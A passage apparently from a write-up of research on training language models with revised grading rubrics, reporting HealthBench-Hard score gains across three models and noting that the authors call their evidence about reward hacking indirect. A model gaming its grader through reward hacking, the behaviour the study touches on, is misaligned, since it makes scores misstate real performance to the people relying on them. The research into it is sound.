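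Training with the revised rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, often by less than a point. On HealthBench-Hard, it produced the highest average score for all three models. On the benchmark's accuracy scale, it raised all three models' scores by 0.4 to 3.2 points over the original models, but beat every competing method for only one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not compare a weak and a strong grader over the course of training, and they describe their evidence about reward hacking as indirect.
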